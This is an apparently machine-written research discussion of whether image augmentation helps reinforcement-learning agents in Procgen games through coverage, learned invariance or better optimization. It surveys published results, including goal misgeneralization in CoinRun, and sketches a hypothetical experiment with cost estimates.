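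Symmetry may account for only part of that gap. EGNN, a simpler equivariant network in the same study, improved by a factor of only about 2.5 with ten times the data, so most of the gap is between two networks that both have built-in rotational symmetry. eSEN also represents geometry in more detail. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) made a better-controlled comparison, using the same network design and settings with built-in symmetry and with augmentation. On a standard set of small molecules, the equivariant version improved faster as data were added, but the augmented version sometimes did better when data were scarce. Geiping and colleagues had found the same pattern with flips.

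In recent work on photographs, building in symmetry has mostly reduced computation rather than improved accuracy. Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025), in *Flopping for FLOPs*, built mirror symmetry into several modern classifiers. On ImageNet, the larger versions matched or beat the standard networks with half the arithmetic operations. Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, added 90-degree rotations and matched a large vision transformer with about 40% fewer operations; some versions did so by dropping the symmetry in the later layers. Bökman and colleagues argue that ordinary networks learn approximate symmetries anyway, so building them in does little harm.

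Building in the wrong symmetry can make a network perform worse, though. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) trained very small networks to decide whether a point lies inside one of up to 12 evenly spaced petals. Averaging a network's output over the rotations that leave the petals unchanged reduced the data it needed. Averaging over the same number of rotations by the wrong angle was worse than not averaging. Unsuitable augmentations can still help, as the upside-down photographs did, probably because a network can learn to treat the altered images differently. It can't do this when the symmetry is part of its design.

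Adly also reports that augmentation exactly matched built-in symmetry when the augmented network averaged over rotations at test time. This result is weak evidence about ordinary augmentation, because the network had also averaged its outputs over all the rotations during training. With averaging at both stages, it performed the same computation as the invariant network.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

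The exchange-rate calculation can be applied to reinforcement learning if researchers train the plain agent on enough different numbers of levels to draw a curve. In two Procgen games, RAD appeared to help as much as doubling the number of levels, which is a single point on such a curve. The classifier results also make the third explanation plausible in games, because random alterations helped even when they added neither useful coverage nor a useful invariance. Their effect on training could easily be larger in reinforcement learning, where training is less stable.

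The size of the gains doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, because an agent gathers its own data. If cropping helps an agent survive longer in a level, it also sees later parts that an agent trained without cropping never reaches, so the two have seen different amounts of the levels even when they train on the same number of them.

Altering an image may also change the correct action. A mirrored photograph of a dog keeps its label, but an agent that should dodge left has to dodge right when the screen is mirrored. A policy with exact flip invariance would respond identically to an enemy on either side. The policy should instead be equivariant, so that mirroring the screen also swaps left and right in its actions.

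Finally, a level differs from an independent image because it can supply thousands of frames, most of them nearly identical to the ones before. An agent trained on 200 levels therefore has many frames but few layouts. A new level adds both, but cropping adds only frames. An augmentation could therefore help as much as millions of extra frames in a game, yet only as much as a very small number of extra levels.

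## Experiments that could separate the two explanations

Each new level in a game like CoinRun changes several things at once. In Procgen, the generator controls the layout, the artwork, and where and when other characters appear, as *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* explains. A higher score on new levels doesn't show which of these changes the agent has learned to handle. Experiments that change one feature at a time can show more, and researchers have already run parts of several.

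### Benchmarks with controllable features

Kirk and colleagues argue that a benchmark controlled only by a random seed supports very few kinds of experiment. Seeds have no structure, so researchers can vary only the number of training levels. If they can set individual features of the levels, they can choose a training range for each feature and test inside or outside it.

An experiment could vary friction between 0.5 and 1 in some training levels, with gravity fixed at 1, and vary gravity over the same range in others, with friction fixed at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses familiar values in a new combination. A test with friction at 0.2 goes outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues recommend benchmarks that let researchers set such features directly and use a generator to fill in the rest.

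*C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) exposes more than 200 settings across the 16 Procgen games, such as the complexity of a maze or the starting size of the fish in BigFish. Each step takes only about 10% longer than in the original. C-Procgen has no standard test protocol, though, so results from different studies could be hard to compare.

Some recent papers report results feature by feature. *VIGOR* (2026) tests agents on simulated robot tasks with seven types of visual distraction at two levels of difficulty. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) applies controlled visual shifts to representations used for planning, and cites three robot benchmarks that vary features such as lighting, textures and camera position. Such tests show which changes an agent can handle, but not whether it handles them because it ignores them or because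 it saw something similar in training.

### Holding out artwork

CoinRun has 34 backgrounds, six styles of ground, five player characters and nine moving obstacles. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 500 levels that used half of this artwork and tested them on 1,000 levels that used the other half. Their method passes each image through a filter with new random weights at every training iteration. It also trains the network to represent the original and filtered images similarly. Agents trained this way solved 58.7% of the test levels, while agents trained with cutout solved 39.8%.

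Laskin and colleagues tested RAD on the same split. Random convolution, colour jitter and coloured cutout helped more than cropping, although cropping was the best augmentation in BigFish. The most useful augmentation therefore seems to depend on what changes between training and testing.

Both explanations predict that recolouring training images will improve performance on held-out backgrounds. Recolouring may teach the agent to ignore colour, but it may also make a training background look like a held-out one. To tell these apart, researchers would have to exclude the held-out colours from the augmentation as well as from the original training images. For example, they could shift hues by up to 60 degrees in training and test at a shift of 120 degrees, where only the invariance explanation predicts that the benefit will last.

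Researchers can also hold out combinations of backgrounds and ground styles by training the agent on each background with only half of the styles. An agent that has learned a separate response to each pair should struggle with the missing pairs, even though it has seen every background and every style. An agent that ignores both background and style should do equally well on all pairs.

Poor results on completely new artwork are harder to interpret, because an agent may ignore backgrounds perfectly but fail to recognize a new kind of enemy. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment by training agents on a single level and then changing only its background. Ordinary PPO agents solved the original level every time but succeeded only 34.6% of the time with new backgrounds. L2 regularization and dropout did not help (34.1% and 25.3%), colour jitter helped a little (43.1%),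 and the random filter helped a lot (78.1%).

L2 regularization narrowed the generalization gap in CoinRun when agents trained on 500 levels. The single-level result suggests that it didn't do so by making agents ignore backgrounds, but it might work differently when agents see more than one background in training.

### Testing backgrounds and layouts separately

*Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ko and Ok, 2022) trained agents on 200 Procgen levels with only one background per game, then tested them separately on new backgrounds and on new levels.

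They also varied when augmentation took place. Their method trains the network to respond to an altered image as it previously responded to the original. InDA alternates this with ordinary PPO training, while ExDA does it only after PPO training has finished, for the equivalent of 0.5 million steps. The table gives average scores as multiples of PPO's score on the same test.

| Augmentation | Method | Training levels | New backgrounds | New levels |
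|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | RAD | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Random convolution | InDA | 0.88 | 1.92 | 0.70 |
| Random convolution | ExDA | 0.98 | 2.11 | 0.87 |
| Crop | RAD | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Crop | InDA | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.80 |
| Crop | ExDA | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

With ExDA, random convolution doubled the score on new backgrounds but slightly lowered the score on training levels, so better play in training can't explain the gain. Because the agent also played no additional levels, the gain must come from the altered images or from an invariance the agent learned from them.

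Cropping seems to work differently. It raised scores on new levels by 80% when agents used it throughout training, but by only 9% when they used it afterwards. If cropping helped mainly by making the final policy tolerant of shifted images, we would expect using it after training to help more. Much of the benefit probably comes from how cropping affects learning, including which states the agent visits. But the phase after training (ExDA) was brief and may not have taught the full invariance. We also can't compare the two augmentations directly, because their averages cover different sets of games.

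### Levels from a different source

A more demanding test uses levels that the training generator did not make. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a new generated level in every episode, then tested them on five human-designed levels.

In Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers, agents trained on gradually harder levels won 57% of the most difficult generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. The generator could produce at least a hundred million different levels, so a shortage of levels did not cause the failure. In Solarfox, an agent earned 63% of the maximum score on the most difficult generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the human-designed ones, although this result comes from a single training run.

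The coverage explanation predicts the Frogs result if the generator never produces some feature that human designers use. But human-designed levels differ from generated ones in many ways, so the result doesn't show what was missing from the generated levels. An agent that relied on an irrelevant pattern in those levels would fail in the same way.

### Changing one feature of a single observation

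Raileanu and colleagues tested invariance by changing only the background of saved observations, without letting the agent play. A more informative test would be to change a feature gradually, from values well inside the trained range to values far outside it. The agent's action probabilities should stay stable throughout if the invariance explanation is right, but only inside the trained range if the coverage explanation is right. Every agent should be tested on the same saved observations, because agents that play differently would otherwise produce different test images.

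This test can mislead. If a change is extreme enough to make an enemy blend into the background, even a good policy should respond differently. The average may also hide a few moments when one wrong action ends the episode. The result also depends on when the policy is tested, because invariance can fade. When Ko and Ok stopped training on crops after 5 million steps in Chaser, the policy's responses to original and cropped images diverged again.

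### Checking that the agent still responds to what matters

A policy that ignores all its observations passes any test of invariance. Each experiment therefore also needs a test in which something relevant to the task changes, as a well-known CoinRun experiment shows.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, with the coin always at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Adding more levels from the original generator could not have revealed this mistake. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

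Those agents had learned the wrong invariance. When the researchers compared images with and without a coin, its presence made no significant difference to the critic's predicted return. The critic's predictions were also an unreliable guide to the agent's behaviour. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times. Tests of invariance should therefore look at the agent's actions as well as its predicted returns.

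An agent can also collect a moved coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, reports that a standard agent reached the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that this small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated a similar baseline by measuring how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

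*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find coins placed anywhere. This may overstate how far invariance extends beyond the training range, because CoinRun keeps the agent at the centre of the picture, so a coin in the middle of a level may look much like one slightly before the end. In Maze, where the agent sees the whole layout, Langosco and colleagues placed the goal at random within a region in one corner. The agents kept relying on the goal's usual location until that region was quite large. How far an agent appears to generalize may therefore depend on whether a new position looks new to the agent.

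One way to combine the two requirements is a sensitivity ratio:

sensitivity ratio = average change in the policy when an irrelevant feature changes / average change in the policy when a relevant feature changes

The relevant change could be removing an obstacle just ahead. A ratio near zero means the agent responds to the obstacle and ignores the irrelevant feature. The ratio isn't meaningful if the agent ignores both.

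### A full grid of levels, augmentation and network size

To measure how the benefit of augmentation changes with the number of levels, researchers need to train agents with and without augmentation on many numbers of levels. If they repeat this with several network sizes, they can calculate the level-equivalent gain for each combination of level count and network size, as researchers have done for image classifiers.

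If ignoring colour lets an agent learn as much from one level as an ordinary agent learns from three, the gain would equal 200 extra levels for an agent trained on 100 and 2,000 for an agent trained on 1,000. If altered images instead supply the variation that a few hundred extra levels would, the gain should level off and then disappear as the number of training levels increases. Under the invariance explanation, the gain might also last longer with a wide network, which can memorize more levels.

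The grid alone can't separate the two explanations, because augmentation that covers every version of each level can also make training on one level as useful as training on three. The grid is better at detecting improvements in learning, which should raise training scores and persist even when every level is new.

The experiment also needs additional ordinary agents trained on more levels than the augmented agents. If augmentation makes training on 4,000 levels as effective as training on 12,000, researchers can measure the gain only if they have trained ordinary agents on at least 12,000 levels.

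### Replacing augmentation with built-in symmetry

Researchers could also compare agents trained on altered images with agents trained only on the original images, but whose networks have the same invariance built in, as they have done with image classifiers. If both gain equally on new levels, the altered images weren't necessary. If the agents trained on altered images do better, augmentation must do something besides teach that invariance. Researchers could then train the networks with built-in invariance on altered images as well, since any additional gain can't come from an invariance they already had.

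This comparison is fair only if the networks are otherwise similar. Using average pooling would make it unfair, because average pooling also removes most of the network's parameters.

Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, made a related comparison by changing what the agent observes. They trained world models, which predict the results of an agent's actions, in a game with four rooms. Each model trained in one room and was tested in the others. Models that received the agent's position and direction made larger errors in new rooms, especially far from the training positions. Models that received distances to nearby obstacles were much more stable, and models that received both fell in between.

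Distances stay the same when a room moves, so distance inputs have the invariance built in. The result shows that invariance can help without more training rooms, at least for one-step predictions. Mesbah and Wu call the distance inputs an optimistic reference because they suit this change so well. New rooms can also differ in layout, so they also ran tests that changed only the location or only the layout.

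### Using altered images that never appear in the test

An augmentation can also alter images in ways the test never does. For example, an agent could train on recoloured images and be tested on the original colours. The recoloured images would not directly cover the test conditions, so if the test score still rises, either learning has improved or the agent has stopped using colour to recognize its training levels. Training scores and the sensitivity ratio can help distinguish these possibilities.

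Such augmentations sometimes helped image classifiers, but the closest results from games are less encouraging. In Ko and Ok's study, random convolution raised scores on new backgrounds but lowered scores on new levels by 13% to 30% with the three methods in the table. This counts against the idea that any random alteration helps an agent learn. It could also mean that random convolution removes visual details the agent needs, so a milder alteration would be a better test.

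### Matching variety without matching the number of levels

Another approach keeps the number of combinations of level and colour scheme fixed but varies the number of levels. Suppose one agent trains on 1,000 levels, each in three colour schemes, and another trains on 3,000 levels, each in one of those schemes. Both see 3,000 combinations, but the second agent sees three times as many layouts. The coverage explanation gives no reason to expect the first agent to do better. If it does, seeing the same level in several colours may have taught it that colour is irrelevant, or it may have learned more efficiently.

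The opposite result would be less informative, because the extra layouts give the second agent an obvious advantage. Whether two training sets are equally varied also depends on which differences the researchers count.

For example, Lee and colleagues trained agents in a 3D maze and tested them with new wall and floor textures. Ordinary agents scored 55 after training with one set of textures and 218 after training with 16 sets. Agents trained with one set and the random filter scored 358. Lee and colleagues conclude that the filter is more effective than a larger number of environments. But the filter changed at every training iteration, so the agents trained with it saw far more than 16 visual versions of the maze.

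### A hypothetical experiment on CoinRun

The following experiment, which is hypothetical, combines these designs. It asks why an agent might benefit from training on images with altered colours.

The augmentation cycles an image's red, green and blue channels, so that red becomes green, green becomes blue and blue becomes red. This gives three colour orders, including the original. Swapping only two channels gives three other orders, which no agent sees in training. Lee and colleagues note that their CoinRun images include two small squares whose colours show the agent's velocity. The experiment leaves these squares unchanged because they matter for the task.

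| Agent | What it trains on | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original colours | 250, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 |
| Augmented | One of the three cyclic orders, chosen at random for each episode | 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 |
| Built-in | Original colours, with outputs averaged over the three cyclic orders | 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 |
| Matched | One fixed cyclic order per level | 3,000 |

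The policy of the built-in agent is

π̄(*a* | *x*) = [π(*a* | *x*) + π(*a* | *gx*) + π(*a* | *g*²*x*)] / 3

where *g* moves the colour channels one step around the cycle. Applying *g* to the image only changes the order of the three terms, so the policy is exactly invariant to cyclic changes.

Each row uses the IMPALA network at standard and double width. With five training runs for each of the 28 conditions, there are 140 agents, each trained for 200 million steps. Training uses 17 of the 34 backgrounds, each with only three of the six ground styles. The coin appears in a random place in every level, so an agent can't succeed just by running to the right.

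Every agent then plays its training levels and several sets of 1,000 new levels. One set uses familiar artwork in the original colours, and another shows the same levels with two colour channels swapped. A third uses combinations of background and ground that were missing from training, and a fourth uses the 17 held-out backgrounds. The researchers also hide the coin to measure how often each agent reaches it by accident. They calculate the sensitivity ratio from 5,000 saved moments, with swapping colours as the irrelevant change and removing an obstacle as the relevant one.

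The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the gains. Comparisons are with the ordinary agent unless noted otherwise.

| Measurement | Coverage | Invariance | Better optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented agent on training levels | About the same | About the same | Higher |
| Augmented agent on new levels, original colours | About the same | Higher | Higher |
| Built-in agent on new levels, original colours | About the same | Higher | About the same |
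| Augmented agent's drop in score when colours are exchanged | About as large | Small | About as large |
| Augmented agent's sensitivity ratio | About the same | Near zero | About the same |
| Augmented agent with 1,000 levels against matched agent with 3,000 | Matched agent ahead | Either could be ahead | Either could be ahead |

The invariance explanation predicts a gain in the original colours only if the ordinary agent uses colour to recognize its training levels. If the agent doesn't, all three kinds of agent may score the same in those colours, and the tests with exchanged colours become more important. The level-equivalent gain in the original colours would then show whether any benefit lasts as levels are added.

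Good results with exchanged colours would be strong evidence that the agent had not learned separate features for each training order. We would learn less from them about harder invariances. The simplest way to ignore cyclic changes is to add the three channels together, which turns the picture grey, and a grey picture also stays the same when two channels are exchanged. The held-out backgrounds are a harder test because they contain new shapes and patterns as well as new colours.

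The results will quite likely be mixed. For example, augmentation might both raise training scores and lower the sensitivity ratio. The built-in agent could then help estimate how much of the gain comes from invariance, although averaging three outputs may itself make training smoother.

### What such an experiment would cost

Langosco and colleagues report that each training run took about 30 hours on a V100, a graphics processor released in 2017. At that rate, 140 agents would need 4,200 processor-hours. The actual total would be higher, because doubling the width roughly quadruples the work in the convolutional layers and the built-in agent processes each image three times. If processing time rose in proportion, the total would be about 16,500 processor-hours, or 11 days on 64 V100s.

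A smaller version could use only the standard width and train ordinary, augmented and built-in agents on 1,000 levels, plus ordinary agents on 4,000. Training these 20 agents would take between 600 and 900 hours. This version would allow most of the comparisons in the table, but it would not show how the benefit changes with the number of levels. Additional tests take little compute once the agents are trained, so it makes sense to cut training conditions before cutting tests.

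Five runs per condition might still be too few to detect a small gain. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a gain of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

### When no experiment can separate them

Sometimes training covers every possible variation of an input. A picture has only one mirror image, for instance, so an agent trained on both versions has no unseen version left to be tested on. If it responds correctly to both, it is invariant or equivariant by definition, even if it uses separate features for each. Researchers could look inside the network for separate features, but the agent would behave the same with or without them.

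Coverage may also raise the score by teaching an invariance. In that case, an experiment might show that removing either one lowers the score, but it can't divide the gain between them.

Training data may also fail to determine which features are irrelevant. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to pass the line to reach the gem. Ignoring shape and ignoring colour would have worked equally well in training, and adding more mazes with yellow lines would not change that, so the researchers have to decide which one counts as the correct invariance.

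Success outside the training range therefore always depends partly on assumptions built into the network or the learning algorithm. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* similarly argues that generalization from only a few contexts is impossible without enough structure and prior information. An agent that handles exchanged colours after training on cyclic ones may do so because a grey picture is easy for its network to compute, and a different network trained on the same images might fail.
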